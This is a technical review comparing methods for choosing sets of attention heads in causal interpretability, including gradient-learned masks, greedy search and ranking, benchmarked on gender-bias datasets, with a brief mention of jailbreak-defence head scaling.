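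Most of these runs are also of little use when the budget is small. Half of the gains come from sets that already contain at least half of the model's heads, and a head that helps there may do nothing in a set of ten. A researcher with a budget of ten can stop each order after ten heads. Each order then gives fewer gains, but they all come from sets within the budget, and measuring one gain for a given head still takes about N runs.

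## How does learning a mask by gradient descent replace the search?

In ranking, greedy search and random sampling, a head is either in the set or out, so the only way to learn about a set is to test it. Mask learning instead gives each head a mask value between 0 and 1, which makes the set effect a smooth function of N values. One backward pass then shows how the effect would change if each value rose slightly. The researcher adjusts all the values at once and repeats both steps until most values are close to 0 or 1. The heads with values near 1 form the selected set.

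### Soft masks

The formula for an intervention stays the same, but mᵢ can now be a fraction:

h̄ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) · fᵢ(ḡᵢ) + mᵢ · h′ᵢ

Suppose a head gives the pronoun an attention weight of 0.8 in the current run and 0.2 in the counterfactual run. With a mask value of 0.3, the weight becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The mixed weights still sum to 1, although the model might never produce them on a real prompt.

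Differentiating the formula gives the direction for each head:

∂F/∂mᵢ = (h′ᵢ − fᵢ(ḡᵢ)) · ∂F/∂h̄ᵢ

When every mask value is 0, the gradient with respect to each mask value is the attribution patching estimate for that head, which uses a single gradient from the clean run. Mask learning recomputes the gradient after every update, with the other heads' mask values at their current settings, so the gradient reflects how heads interact.

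The invented five-head example, in which heads A and B are redundant and D and E are synergistic, shows the difference. We assume that each head's effect is proportional to its mask value, and each interaction is proportional to the product of the two heads' mask values.

| Head | Gradient with all masks at 0 | With all masks at 0.5 | With D and E at 1, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
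| B | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

At the clean run, D and E look worthless. With all masks at 0.5, they have the largest gradients.

The researcher can reduce the set to two heads by adding a penalty for each unit of mask value and raising it slowly from zero. At first every gradient exceeds the penalty, so all five mask values rise to 1. B drops out when the penalty passes 0.5, because A makes it nearly redundant. C drops out at 2 and A at 5. That leaves D and E, the best pair, which ranking and greedy search both missed.

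The sparsity penalty has to start low. If it is 5.1 from the beginning, all five mask values fall to zero, because heads D and E are each only half included and neither yet gains enough from the other to offset the penalty.

### PGB-CT step by step

Yan and colleagues call their method penalized gradient-based causal tracing (PGB-CT). Its sets usually come close to those of greedy search in effect, and on larger models it runs faster than ranking. The procedure is:

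1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Draw a mini-batch, a small group of examples from the dataset. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store the values of every head.
3. Run the original prompts with each head's values mixed according to its mask value, and compute the effect F.
4. Compute the loss: 1/(1 + F) + λ₁ · Σmᵢ + λ₂ · Σmᵢ(1 − mᵢ).
5. Run a backward pass and move every mask value in the direction that lowers the loss. Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The model's own weights never change.
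6. After each epoch, meaning one pass through the dataset, select the heads with mask values above 0.5. If there are at most k of them, stop. Otherwise, raise λ₁ and λ₂ and return to step 2.

The budget k appears only in the stopping rule. The paper's pseudocode applies this rule after every mini-batch instead of after every epoch, which could end training before the mask values have settled.

For attention heads, Yan and colleagues train for 15 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each mask value. Its first step moves every mask value by about 0.1, however small the gradient, and a value can go from 0.5 to 0 or 1 in about five steps if its gradient keeps the same sign. A head with almost no effect can therefore cross the threshold quickly, in a direction that depends on λ₁ and on which examples come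 first.

### Why the loss uses 1/(1 + F)

The bias metric has no upper limit, so its gradients can become very large. Taking the inverse keeps this part of the loss between 0 and 1 when the effect is positive, but a negative effect pushes the value above 1. Yan and colleagues give the range without this condition, and report that its stability makes the penalties easier to tune across metrics.

The inverse also makes the penalties stricter as the set's effect, F, grows. When F rises by a small amount, the loss falls by that amount divided by (1 + F)². Ignoring λ₂, a head is worth including only if it raises F by more than about λ₁ · (1 + F)². That threshold is λ₁ when F is 0 and nine times λ₁ when F is 2.

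Training on mini-batches favours sets of heads whose effect is consistent across batches. Suppose one set has an effect of 0 on one mini-batch and 3 on another. Its average effect is 1.5, and its average loss before penalties is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. A set with an effect of 0.8 on both has a lower loss, 0.556, so training favours it although its average effect is about half as large. Larger mini-batches reduce this mismatch with the stated objective, the average effect. The mismatch may be useful to someone who wants heads that matter on most sentences.

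### The two penalties

The λ₁ penalty charges for every unit of mask value, like the price in the five-head example. The λ₂ penalty charges for indecision, because m(1 − m) is 0.25 at m = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For one head, the slope of the two penalties together is

λ₁ + λ₂(1 − 2m)

Setting this to zero gives the tipping point:

m = (1 + λ₁/λ₂)/2

Above this tipping point, the penalties push a mask value towards 1, and below it towards 0. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, which Yan and colleagues use in one experiment, the tipping point is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Every mask value starts at 0.5, so the penalties initially push all of them down, and a head's value passes 0.55 only if the rest of the loss pushes it up. If λ₁ equals λ₂, the tipping point is 1, and the penalties push down every value below 1.

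The tipping point of 0.55 applies to a head that makes no difference to the effect. For other heads, the mask value rises only if the head's *benefit*, the rate at which it lowers 1/(1 + F), exceeds the slope of the penalties. With the same λ₁ and λ₂, the benefit required is:

| Current mask value | Benefit needed for the value to rise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.0009 |

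A head at 0 can return if other heads make it useful enough, but it needs eleven times the benefit it needed at the start. A head at 1 stays there unless it is clearly harmful, so a head that becomes redundant late in training tends to stay in the set. When λ₁ is larger than λ₂, even a head at 1 needs a positive benefit to stay.

This is why the penalties start small and rise. Early on, the benefits of the heads outweigh the penalties and determine which way the values move. Later, the penalties dominate and push the remaining values to 0 or 1. Yan and colleagues raise both penalty weights linearly with the number of epochs, and report that starting with high weights gave worse results.

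They also removed each penalty in turn on GPT2-small with WinoGender. Training never reached a small set without λ₁. Removing λ₂ still produced small sets, but their effects were lower. Both results fit the explanation above, although they come from one model and 44 sentences.

### Desiderata-based component masking

Researchers used learned masks to shrink networks before they used them to explain behaviour. The obvious penalty is the number of non-zero mask values, called the L0 norm, but this count has no useful gradient because it stays the same when a value changes slightly. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) instead used random gates and penalised the expected number of open ones, which does have a gradient. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) applied differentiable selection to attention heads in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*. Their goal was a smaller model, and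 they kept training the remaining weights during pruning, as Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *AttentionSwitch*. That suits compression, but the remaining heads may learn to do the work of the removed ones, so the result is weaker evidence about the original model.

Davies and colleagues (2023) used a mask on a frozen model to find the parts that bind variables to values. Their method, desiderata-based component masking (DCM), starts from a list of requirements for the intervention. As Yan and colleagues describe the data, a prompt might read "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", with the answer 7. Copying the chosen parts from a counterfactual prompt where x is 4 should change the answer to 6. Copying them from a counterfactual prompt with a minus sign in place of the plus should leave the answer at 7. Parts that meet both requirements carry the value of x but not the operation.

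Yan and colleagues tested DCM and concluded that it fails in practice. It found some sets close to those of PGB-CT, but only at certain sizes, and it often missed the size they asked for. They attribute this to its penalty, which approximates the L0 norm and doesn't specifically push mask values away from 0.5. In their comparison on WinoGender, both methods selected a similar fraction of the heads after rounding, but many of DCM's unrounded values were far from 0 and 1.

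This account comes from a competitor, and the evidence for it is thin. Yan and colleagues report only one penalty weight for DCM (0.00001) and one pair of weights for PGB-CT. They infer that DCM loses more of its effect in rounding, but give no figures for the effect before and after. They also object that DCM maximises the raw metric, whose scale can vary widely. This is a problem for their ratio, which has no upper limit, but by their own description DCM was built for the probability of a target token, which cannot exceed 1. A fairer test would tune DCM's penalty as thoroughly as PGB-CT's weights and measure each method's effect before and after rounding.

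### Masks that are binary during training

Using only zeros and ones in the forward pass also avoids rounding problems. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, did this to study why language models repeat irrelevant words from their context. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". They looked for heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B whose removal restores the preference for "Beijing".

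Each head has a score αᵢ that can be any number. At every training step, the procedure adds random noise gᵢ from a logistic distribution and computes

m̃ᵢ = σ((αᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

where σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. This construction is a *Gumbel-sigmoid*. In the forward pass, the procedure rounds m̃ᵢ to 0 or 1 and zeroes the heads that get a 1. In the backward pass, it ignores the rounding and uses the gradient of m̃ᵢ.

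The rounded value is 1 with probability σ(αᵢ) at any temperature, so a head with a score of 2 is in the set 88% of the time. Each training step tests one random set and changes the probability for every head, so training amounts to random sampling with probabilities that improve along the way.

The loss falls as the *margin* (the logit difference between the right answer and the distracting one) rises, and it includes a penalty of 0.025 times the average of σ(αᵢ). Including all 1,024 heads would add only 0.025 to the loss, while the final sets raised the margin by several units, so the penalty does little to keep the set small. Zheng and Shi get a small set by ranking the heads by score after training and keeping the top 80. They chose 80 after comparing 20, 40, 60 and 80 on held-out prompts.

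Taking the top k heads from a learned ranking is not the same as learning a set of k heads. The table gives *recovery*, the share of the lost margin that removing the heads restores. A value above 1 means the margin ends up larger than it was without the distraction. The learned ranking comes from a search on a mixture of relations. The other ranks heads by how often they reached the top 80 in separate searches on 19 types of relation.

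| Heads removed | Recovery, learned ranking | Recovery, ranking by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| 40 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| 80 | 1.464 | 1.350 |

Recovery is seven times higher with 80 heads than with 20, so the learned ranking does not put the most effective small set of heads at the top. With a budget of 20, counting how often each head turned up worked much better. The first 20 heads from a search that ended with 80 may therefore not be a good set for a researcher with a small budget.

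### Selecting exactly k heads

AttentionSwitch, a method from Obidov and colleagues, defends a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. Its mask selects a fixed number of heads, and the method learns how much to amplify or weaken each head's output while the model's weights stay frozen.

Each head has a score, and every training step adds random noise to the scores. In the forward pass, the k heads with the highest noisy scores get a mask value of 1 and the rest get 0. This choice has no gradient, so in the backward pass a smooth substitute replaces the mask:

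m̃ = k · softmax(z/τ)

where z is the list of noisy scores. For example, take four heads with noisy scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.5, a budget of two and a temperature of 1. The forward mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), while the substitute is (1.07, 0.65, 0.20, 0.09). Both add up to 2. Raising one head's score lowers the substitute values of all the others, so the heads compete for places.

The training procedure first learns scaling rules for all heads for 8 epochs, with no selection. It then learns the selection and the scaling rules together for 12 epochs. Finally, it fixes the k heads with the highest scores, this time without noise, and refines their scaling rules for another 8 epochs.

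This design has no penalty weight to tune and always meets the budget. However, the researcher has to retrain for every new k, and the set must contain exactly k heads even if fewer would do better. The fixed set size matters little in AttentionSwitch, because a scaling factor of 1 leaves a selected head unchanged. It would matter more when copying attention weights, because every selected head receives its counterfactual weights, whether they help or harm.

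Obidov and colleagues tested whether it helps to learn which heads to scale and how much to scale them at the same time. They trained on 30 prompts, limited the selection to 20% of the heads, and averaged the results over five models. The models rejected 96.6% of harmful prompts when selection and scaling were learned together, 92.7% when the heads were selected first, and 94.7% with the heads chosen by ASGuard, an earlier defence. Scaling all the heads gave 92.3%. The best heads therefore seem to depend on the intervention. The experiment doesn't show that a learned mask beats ranking or greedy search when the intervention is fixed in advance.

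### Causal Head Gating

A mask can also sort heads by role. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it, the reverse of the masks above. The method needs only text that the model should predict well, without counterfactual prompts.

A single fit can't distinguish a useful head from an irrelevant one, because training doesn't push either head's gate closed. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates without a penalty first, then continue from that result twice, once with a small penalty that pushes gates open and once with a small penalty that pushes them closed.

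| Role of the head | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | near 1 | near 1 |
| Interfering: it harms the task | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

The method doesn't limit how many heads it selects, so the number of facilitating heads depends on the task. Across four Llama models, about a quarter of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on syntax and common-sense questions, and just over half did on mathematics. To choose ten heads, a researcher would have to rank them by score and keep the top ten, which raises the same problem as in Zheng and Shi's search.

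### Different runs, different heads

Gradient descent moves downhill from where it starts and can stop at a set that is good but not the best. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the global minimum.

Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds and found that the heads' classifications varied between runs. On the syntax task in Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1% of the heads counted as facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.2% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. They conclude that these models contain many different sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active.

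This variation is harmless, and even useful, if the goal is to change the model's behaviour, because the researcher can train several masks, measure each rounded set with one interventional run, and keep the best. But a single mask is weak evidence of which heads produce the behaviour, because another run might leave out most of its heads. Heads that appear in nearly every run are safer to name as responsible. PGB-CT always starts at 0.5, so its runs differ only in the order of the examples. They may therefore agree more often, but agreement between runs with the same starting point doesn't rule out other good sets.

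### Hitting the budget and rounding the mask

When penalties control the size of the set, the researcher can't directly set the number of heads to ten. Yan and colleagues search over values of the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ between 0 and 0.1. Trying every combination of five values for each takes 25 training runs. The settings also don't carry over from one model to another. With both weights at 0.001, the fraction of heads selected differed across sizes of GPT-2.

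Mask training may be unable to produce sets of some sizes. In the five-head example, D and E stay in the set until the penalty per head reaches 8.5, then drop out together because each has little effect without the other. The set shrinks from two heads to none, so a researcher who wants one head gets none, although A alone has an effect of 5. Yan and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. When asked for a single head, PGB-CT usually found the best one in the smaller GPT-2 models, but in harder settings it had trouble narrowing the set down to exactly one. If training ends with fewer heads than the researcher wants, a few steps of greedy search can add the rest.

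Rounding can also remove part of the effect that training found. Suppose 20 heads have mask values of 0.4 and each would add 0.01 to the effect at full strength. If the effects add up, these heads contribute 0.08 under the soft mask, and rounding them all to 0 removes that contribution. If the values were 0.6, rounding would keep all 20 heads and might exceed the budget. The λ₂ penalty and binary forward passes both make such losses less likely, but only an interventional run with the final binary mask can measure its actual effect.

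### Gradients and memory

Mask learning needs a metric with a useful gradient, whereas a search can maximise anything a researcher can measure, including the number of correct answers or a human grader's verdict. Accuracy doesn't change when a mask value changes slightly, so mask learning needs a smooth substitute, such as the probability of the right answer.

Learning a mask also takes more memory than a search. The backward pass reuses intermediate values from every layer, which a plain forward pass can discard as it goes. The experimenter also has to keep the counterfactual values of all heads at once, whereas ranking needs those of only one head at a time. In GPT2-xl, the attention weights come to 480,000 numbers for a 20-token prompt and 1.2 billion for a 1,000-token prompt. The latter take 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, though about half are zeros because tokens don't attend to later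 ones. WinoGender and WinoBias sentences are so short that this doesn't matter. On long prompts, copying head outputs takes far less memory than copying attention weights, because a head has one output vector per position instead of one weight for every pair of positions.

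## Which method finds the set with the largest effect?

In an early comparison, Vig and colleagues plotted the effect of intervening on growing sets of heads chosen by top-k ranking and by greedy search. In GPT2-small, intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144 on WinoBias, which was typical. Across four versions of GPT-2, it took 6% to 8% of the heads to match the effect of all of them on WinoBias and 4% to 5% on WinoGender.

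This shows that a few heads are enough, but not which method chooses them best. Matching the effect of all the heads is weak evidence that a method chooses well, because a set without the harmful heads can have a larger effect. Vig and colleagues also don't report the gap between the two curves.

Yan and colleagues compared ranking, greedy search, random sampling and their own gradient method, PGB-CT, on seven models. In each model, they measured the effect of sets containing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the heads. For random sampling, they reported the best of 1,000 sets. They ran greedy search only on the three smallest GPT-2 models because it took too long on the others. The smallest, DistilGPT2, is a compressed version of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

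The tables give the effects at 10% and 40% of the heads, first on the 44 sentences of WinoGender.

| Model | Random | Ranking | Greedy | PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.0082 / 0.0100 | 0.0100 / 0.0128 | 0.0103 / 0.0140 | 0.0103 / 0.0137 |
| GPT2-small | 0.027 / 0.037 | 0.037 / 0.044 | 0.040 / 0.050 | 0.039 / 0.049 |
| GPT2-medium | 0.138 / 0.173 | 0.191 / 0.205 | 0.208 / 0.237 | 0.203 / 0.233 |
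| GPT2-large | 0.085 / 0.128 | 0.146 / 0.168 | not run | 0.152 / 0.192 |
| GPT2-xl | 0.047 / 0.098 | 0.155 / 0.188 | not run | 0.159 / 0.212 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.032 / 0.038 | 0.041 / 0.044 | not run | 0.042 / 0.050 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.326 / 0.418 | 0.450 / 0.366 | not run | 0.366 / 2.449 |

These are the results on the 160 sentences of WinoBias:

| Model | Random | Ranking | Greedy | PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
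| DistilGPT2 | 0.0128 / 0.0160 | 0.0157 / 0.0181 | 0.0159 / 0.0192 | 0.0159 / 0.0190 |
| GPT2-small | 0.080 / 0.103 | 0.108 / 0.114 | 0.111 / 0.120 | 0.109 / 0.119 |
| GPT2-medium | 0.190 / 0.336 | 0.374 / 0.388 | 0.391 / 0.420 | 0.381 / 0.404 |
| GPT2-large | 0.164 / 0.297 | 0.353 / 0.364 | not run | 0.356 / 0.383 |
| GPT2-xl | 0.221 / 0.460 | 0.523 / 0.539 | not run | 0.546 / 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.064 / 0.085 | 0.089 / 0.092 | not run | 0.090 / 0.097 |
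| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.322 / 0.351 | 0.279 / 0.415 | not run | 0.752 / 2.747 |

Greedy search gives the highest effect wherever Yan and colleagues ran it, apart from two ties with PGB-CT in DistilGPT2. PGB-CT reaches 96% to 100% of the greedy effect across all 24 comparisons.

Small differences in these tables may not be reliable, because each entry is a single number with no measure of how much it would vary between runs or samples of sentences. Yan and colleagues also tried many penalty weights for PGB-CT and don't say how many masks they trained for each entry. If they reported the best of several, PGB-CT had more chances to find a set with a large effect than ranking or greedy search, which each produce one set for a given budget.

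### How far behind is ranking?

Yan and colleagues conclude that ranking does not scale well, because its gap to greedy search and PGB-CT grows with model size. On WinoBias, the gap to PGB-CT at 40% of the heads grows from 0.001 in DistilGPT2 to 0.037 in GPT2-xl. But on WinoGender, it peaks at 0.028 in GPT2-medium and is 0.024 in both larger models.

However, the effects are also much larger in the bigger models. The next table therefore gives each result as a share of the best method's effect, with WinoGender first and WinoBias second.

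| Model | Heads | Random at 10% | Ranking at 10% | Ranking at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 72 | 80% / 81% | 97% / 99% | 91% / 94% |
| GPT2-small | 144 | 68% / 72% | 93% / 97% | 88% / 95% |
| GPT2-medium | 384 | 66% / 49% | 92% / 96% | 86% / 92% |
| GPT2-large | 720 | 56% / 46% | 96% / 99% | 88% / 95% |
| GPT2-xl | 1,200 | 30% / 40% | 97% / 96% | 89% / 94% |

Ranking's share does not decline steadily as the models grow. The two largest models have no greedy result, so the best method there is PGB-CT, and ranking's true share may be a few points lower. Even so, the table gives little support to the claim that ranking scales badly. Random sampling does scale badly, with its share on WinoGender at 10% of the heads dropping from 80% in DistilGPT2 to 30% in GPT2-xl.

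Ranking works better for small sets than for large ones. With 10% of the heads, it reaches at least 92% of the best effect in every GPT-2 model, but it falls further behind as the set grows. The strongest heads are easy to identify when each is scored individually, but the effect of adding a weaker head depends more on which heads are already in the set.

Ranking does so well partly because the interactions between heads are small compared with the largest single-head effect. In Yan and colleagues' heat map of pairwise deviations for three layers of GPT2-small on WinoBias, the colour scale runs only from about −0.0004 to +0.0048, while the best single head in that model has an effect of 0.105. But greedy search beats ranking by only 0.006 at 40% of the heads, and two pairs with deviations near the top of the scale could account for that.

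### The same effect with fewer heads

The shares overstate how well ranking works for someone who wants a small set. In GPT2-medium on WinoGender, greedy search reaches 0.208 with 38 heads, while ranking reaches 0.205 with 154. In GPT2-xl on WinoBias, PGB-CT reaches 0.546 with 120 heads, more than ranking does with 480.

In every model except DistilGPT2, the PGB-CT set with 20% of the heads has at least as large an effect as the ranked set with 40%, on both collections of sentences. A method that takes interactions into account can therefore halve the number of heads needed, even where it raises the effect by only a few per cent.

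Part of the reason is that adding more heads from the ranking barely increases the effect. In GPT2-xl on WinoBias, going from 120 heads (10%) to 480 (40%) raises it only from 0.523 to 0.539. A slightly better choice of heads can therefore increase the effect as much as adding hundreds of heads from the ranking. A researcher who starts with the top-ranked 40% could also get most of the reduction in heads by keeping only the top 10%, with a slightly smaller effect.

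### When one head does most of the work

In GPT2-medium, the best single head has almost the same effect as the 38 top-ranked heads together (0.189 against 0.191 on WinoGender, and 0.377 against 0.374 on WinoBias). The best set of 154 heads reaches 0.237 and 0.420, so the best single head has 80% to 90% of the largest effect that any method found.

This makes it hard to compare methods by their total effect, because ranking and greedy search both start with that head. The differences are much clearer in what the rest of the set adds to it:

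| GPT2-medium, 154 heads | Gain over the best head, WinoGender | Gain over the best head, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| PGB-CT | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Ranking | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Random | −0.016 | −0.041 |

By this measure, ranking achieves only a third of greedy search's gain on WinoGender and a quarter on WinoBias. PGB-CT nearly matches greedy search on WinoGender but falls well behind on WinoBias, where it had looked almost as good. The best random set does worse than the single head, even though about 400 of the 1,000 random sets of this size would contain that head. The other heads in those sets must lower the effect overall.

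GPT2-medium is an extreme case. In GPT2-small on WinoGender, the best head alone has an effect of 0.019, compared with 0.050 for the greedy set of 40% of heads. Top-k ranking achieves about 80% of the greedy gain. On WinoBias, the best head alone has an effect of 0.105, compared with 0.120 for the greedy set.

The choice of method therefore depends on what the set is for. To shift GPT2-medium's output, a researcher could use one head without searching for a larger set. To find the other heads that contribute, the researcher needs a method that tests or trains heads together, because the ranking gives little information about what its later choices do in combination.

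### The exceptions in Llama

PGB-CT beats ranking in 55 of the 56 comparisons in Yan and colleagues' results. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B on WinoGender at 10% of the heads, where ranking has an effect of 0.450 and PGB-CT has 0.366. This contradicts their statement that PGB-CT beats ranking in every model and at every size.

A second exception applies if the budget is an upper limit, as in the problem they set out to solve. At 20% of the heads, PGB-CT reaches 0.444 and the ranked set reaches 0.416, but a researcher who may use up to 20% can keep the smaller ranked set, which has an effect of 0.450. PGB-CT does better only at 30%, where it reaches 0.477.

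Random sampling also beats ranking twice in this model, on WinoGender at 40% of the heads (0.418 against 0.366) and on WinoBias at 10% (0.322 against 0.279). On WinoGender, the smaller ranked set would again have been the better choice. That doesn't explain the WinoBias result, where the 51 heads with the highest single-head effects have a smaller combined effect than the best of 1,000 random sets. This is strong evidence that the heads interact.

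PGB-CT produces the largest effects in either table when applied to Llama. On WinoGender, its effect rises from 0.477 at 30% of the heads to 2.449 at 40%, while no other method exceeds 0.450 at any set size. Yan and colleagues see Llama as a case where ranking fails and only a search over whole sets succeeds.

A few sentences could account for the difference in average effect. With 44 sentences, the average would rise from 0.477 to 2.449 if the effect on just one of them rose by 87. The lead on WinoBias appears at all four sizes, which makes chance less likely, but the same few sentences could be responsible each time. The median effect, or the number of sentences on which the ratio rises, would show whether the set changes the model's behaviour generally.

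### Why a larger ratio can mean a worse set

The bias metric grows when the anti-stereotypical continuation becomes more likely, but it also grows without bound as the probability of the stereotypical continuation approaches zero.

In GPT2-medium, intervening on the best sets of attention heads has about as much effect as changing the prompt. When Vig and colleagues swapped the pronoun itself, they measured total effects of 0.231 on the same 44 sentences and 0.474 on the same 160. The greedy sets of 40% of the heads reach 0.237 and 0.420. The match is only approximate because the two papers average token probabilities differently.

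The results for neurons are very different. Both papers used the Professions collection, which has 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The continuations are the single words "he" and "she", so the difference in averaging disappears. Vig and colleagues measured the total effect by replacing the profession with "man" or "woman". Yan and colleagues chose up to 15% of the neurons and copied their values from the changed prompt.

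| Model | Total effect of changing the word | Ranked neurons | Neurons chosen by PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 131 | 149 | 2,308 |
| GPT2-small | 112 | 141 | 8,655 |
| GPT2-medium | 116 | 125 | 6.8 × 10⁷ |
| GPT2-large | 97 | not run | 6.9 × 10⁹ |
| GPT2-xl | 225 | not run | 6.6 × 10¹¹ |

In GPT2-xl, copying 15% of the neurons has about three billion times the effect of changing the word. Changing the word changes all the neurons, and Vig and colleagues point out that copying every neuron gives exactly the total effect. The remaining 85% must therefore lower the ratio when they change too. PGB-CT selected neurons that raise the ratio and left out those that counteract them, which puts the model in a state that neither prompt produces.

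That is a valid answer to Yan and colleagues' problem, which is to find the largest effect, but it is a poor guide to which neurons carry the gender information from the prompt to the output. For that purpose, a good set is a small one that reproduces the total effect. The ranked neurons come much closer to the total effect, exceeding it by 8% to 25%.

This example shows what the ratio leaves out. The original probabilities come from Vig and colleagues' example "The nurse said that", and the results of the two interventions are invented. The last column uses one of their alternative metrics. The two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "she" is subtracted from that of "he", and the metric is the change in this difference. It cannot exceed 2.

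| | "he" | "she" | Effect by the ratio | Effect by the rescaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1% | 22.4% | | |
| Set 1 | 90% | 0.1% | about 6,500 | 1.75 |
| Set 2 | 0.001% | 10⁻¹⁰% | about 72 million | 1.76 |

Set 1 makes the model predict "he". Set 2 stops the model from producing either pronoun and has probably damaged it, yet its effect measured by the ratio is 11,000 times larger than set 1's. The rescaled difference removes most of this gap, but set 2 still scores slightly higher because the measure doesn't account for the combined probability of the two pronouns. A researcher should therefore check that probability as well.

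Vig and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with three alternative metrics and found similar patterns. Those analyses covered total effects, single heads, whole layers and the strongest neurons, but not sets that a search had optimised for one metric. Metrics that agree on ordinary interventions can disagree sharply on an optimised set if its high score depends on a weakness in one of them.

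PGB-CT's training loss is barely sensitive to differences between these huge values. The loss contains 1/(1 + F), which is 0.0044 for an effect of 225 and practically zero for 6.6 × 10¹¹. A three-billion-fold increase in the reported metric therefore improves the loss by at most 0.0044.

The metric also affects which parts of a model a search selects. When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons in one pool, the search chose almost only neurons. They attribute this to the greater number of neurons and their much stronger combined effect. But this stronger effect partly means that neurons can push the ratio further past the total effect, which doesn't make them more important to the behaviour on ordinary prompts.

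The paper's results on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements such as the location of the Space Needle, have a separate problem. The paper defines the effect for this task as the drop in the probability of the correct answer, which cannot exceed 1, but it reports an effect of 21,156 for neurons in GPT2-small. The reported effects must come from a different measure, which the paper doesn't identify, so they can't support a comparison of methods.

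### When overshooting lowers the score

In BUC, the greedy method from Li and colleagues, a set loses points on both removal and recovery if it changes the output too far.

They compared BUC with two rankings of heads, one by attribution and one by the effect of patching each head alone. Within each symbol order, all three methods selected the same number of heads. The table shows removal, recovery (averaged over both directions of copying), and their sum, which is at most 2.

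| Order of the symbols | BUC: removal / recovery | Attribution: removal / recovery | Sum: BUC / attribution / patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 | 1.880 / 1.880 / 1.865 |
| All Cs first | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 | 1.414 / 1.352 / 1.285 |
| Alternating | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 | 1.830 / 1.765 / 1.695 |
| Random | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 | 1.689 / 1.611 / 1.520 |

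BUC has the highest sum in three of the four orders and ties with attribution in the fourth. Ranking by attribution reaches at least 95% of BUC's sum in every order. Ranking's share is similar at 10% of the heads in GPT-2, although the model, task, intervention and metric all differ.

BUC's advantage comes entirely from recovery. In the three orders where it leads, its recovery is 0.083 to 0.111 higher than the attribution ranking's, but its removal is 0.018 to 0.049 lower. For someone who only wants to zero the heads, the attribution ranking is slightly better in all four orders and doesn't require a search.

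The search also doesn't change whether a set passes the thresholds that Li and colleagues apply, 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. The sets from BUC and the attribution ranking both pass in three orders and both fail when all the Cs come first.

The ranking by single-head patching does worst, although it uses measured effects. This is weak evidence against patching in general, because Li and colleagues ranked heads by recovery in one direction of copying but scored the sets on removal and on recovery in both directions. Ranking heads by the full score might have done better.

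In separate runs at higher numerical precision, Li and colleagues gave both BUC and the attribution ranking a budget of eight heads. BUC's average of removal and recovery was higher than the ranking's by 0.006 with all the Bs first, 0.030 with all the Cs first, 0.031 for alternating symbols and 0.039 for the random order. Only the random order has enough different prompts for a confidence interval, which runs from 0.015 to 0.065. BUC's advantage on the random order is probably real, but it may be very small.

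### When the intervention is learned too

The comparisons so far fix the intervention and vary the choice of heads. AttentionSwitch, a jailbreak defence by Obidov and colleagues, learns the intervention and the choice of heads together. The model failed to reject 3.4% of harmful prompts with the heads AttentionSwitch selected, compared with 5.3% when AttentionSwitch scaled the heads that ASGuard ranks highest.

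This comparison is closer to practical use than a bias ratio because it measures the behaviour the defender wants to change, on prompts outside the training data. But ASGuard chooses heads by its own criterion, so the result doesn't show how well ranking heads by the effect of AttentionSwitch's scaling would work.

Obidov and colleagues also varied the number of heads, with 30, 60 and 120 training prompts. The rejection rate peaked when they scaled about 20% to 30% of the heads, then declined and became less consistent as they added more. The share of harmless requests that the models answered stayed fairly stable.

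A likely cause of this decline is that each extra head adds parameters to fit from the same few prompts. If so, a small budget can improve the result by limiting the number of parameters, even if a larger set could in principle do at least as well. Harmful heads cannot fully explain the decline, because AttentionSwitch can leave a selected head unchanged.

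## How long does each method take as models grow?

Greedy search finds the strongest sets, but Yan and colleagues completed it only on their three smallest models because it takes so long. They timed every method on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. These are their times in minutes on the 44 sentences of WinoGender:

| Model | Heads | Ranking | Greedy, to 40% of heads | Best of 1,000 random sets | PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
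| DistilGPT2 | 72 | 0.18 | 3.57 | 2.23 | 0.43 |
| GPT2-small | 144 | 0.50 | 23.03 | 3.54 | 0.79 |
| GPT2-medium | 384 | 2.76 | 357.28 | 7.23 | 1.56 |
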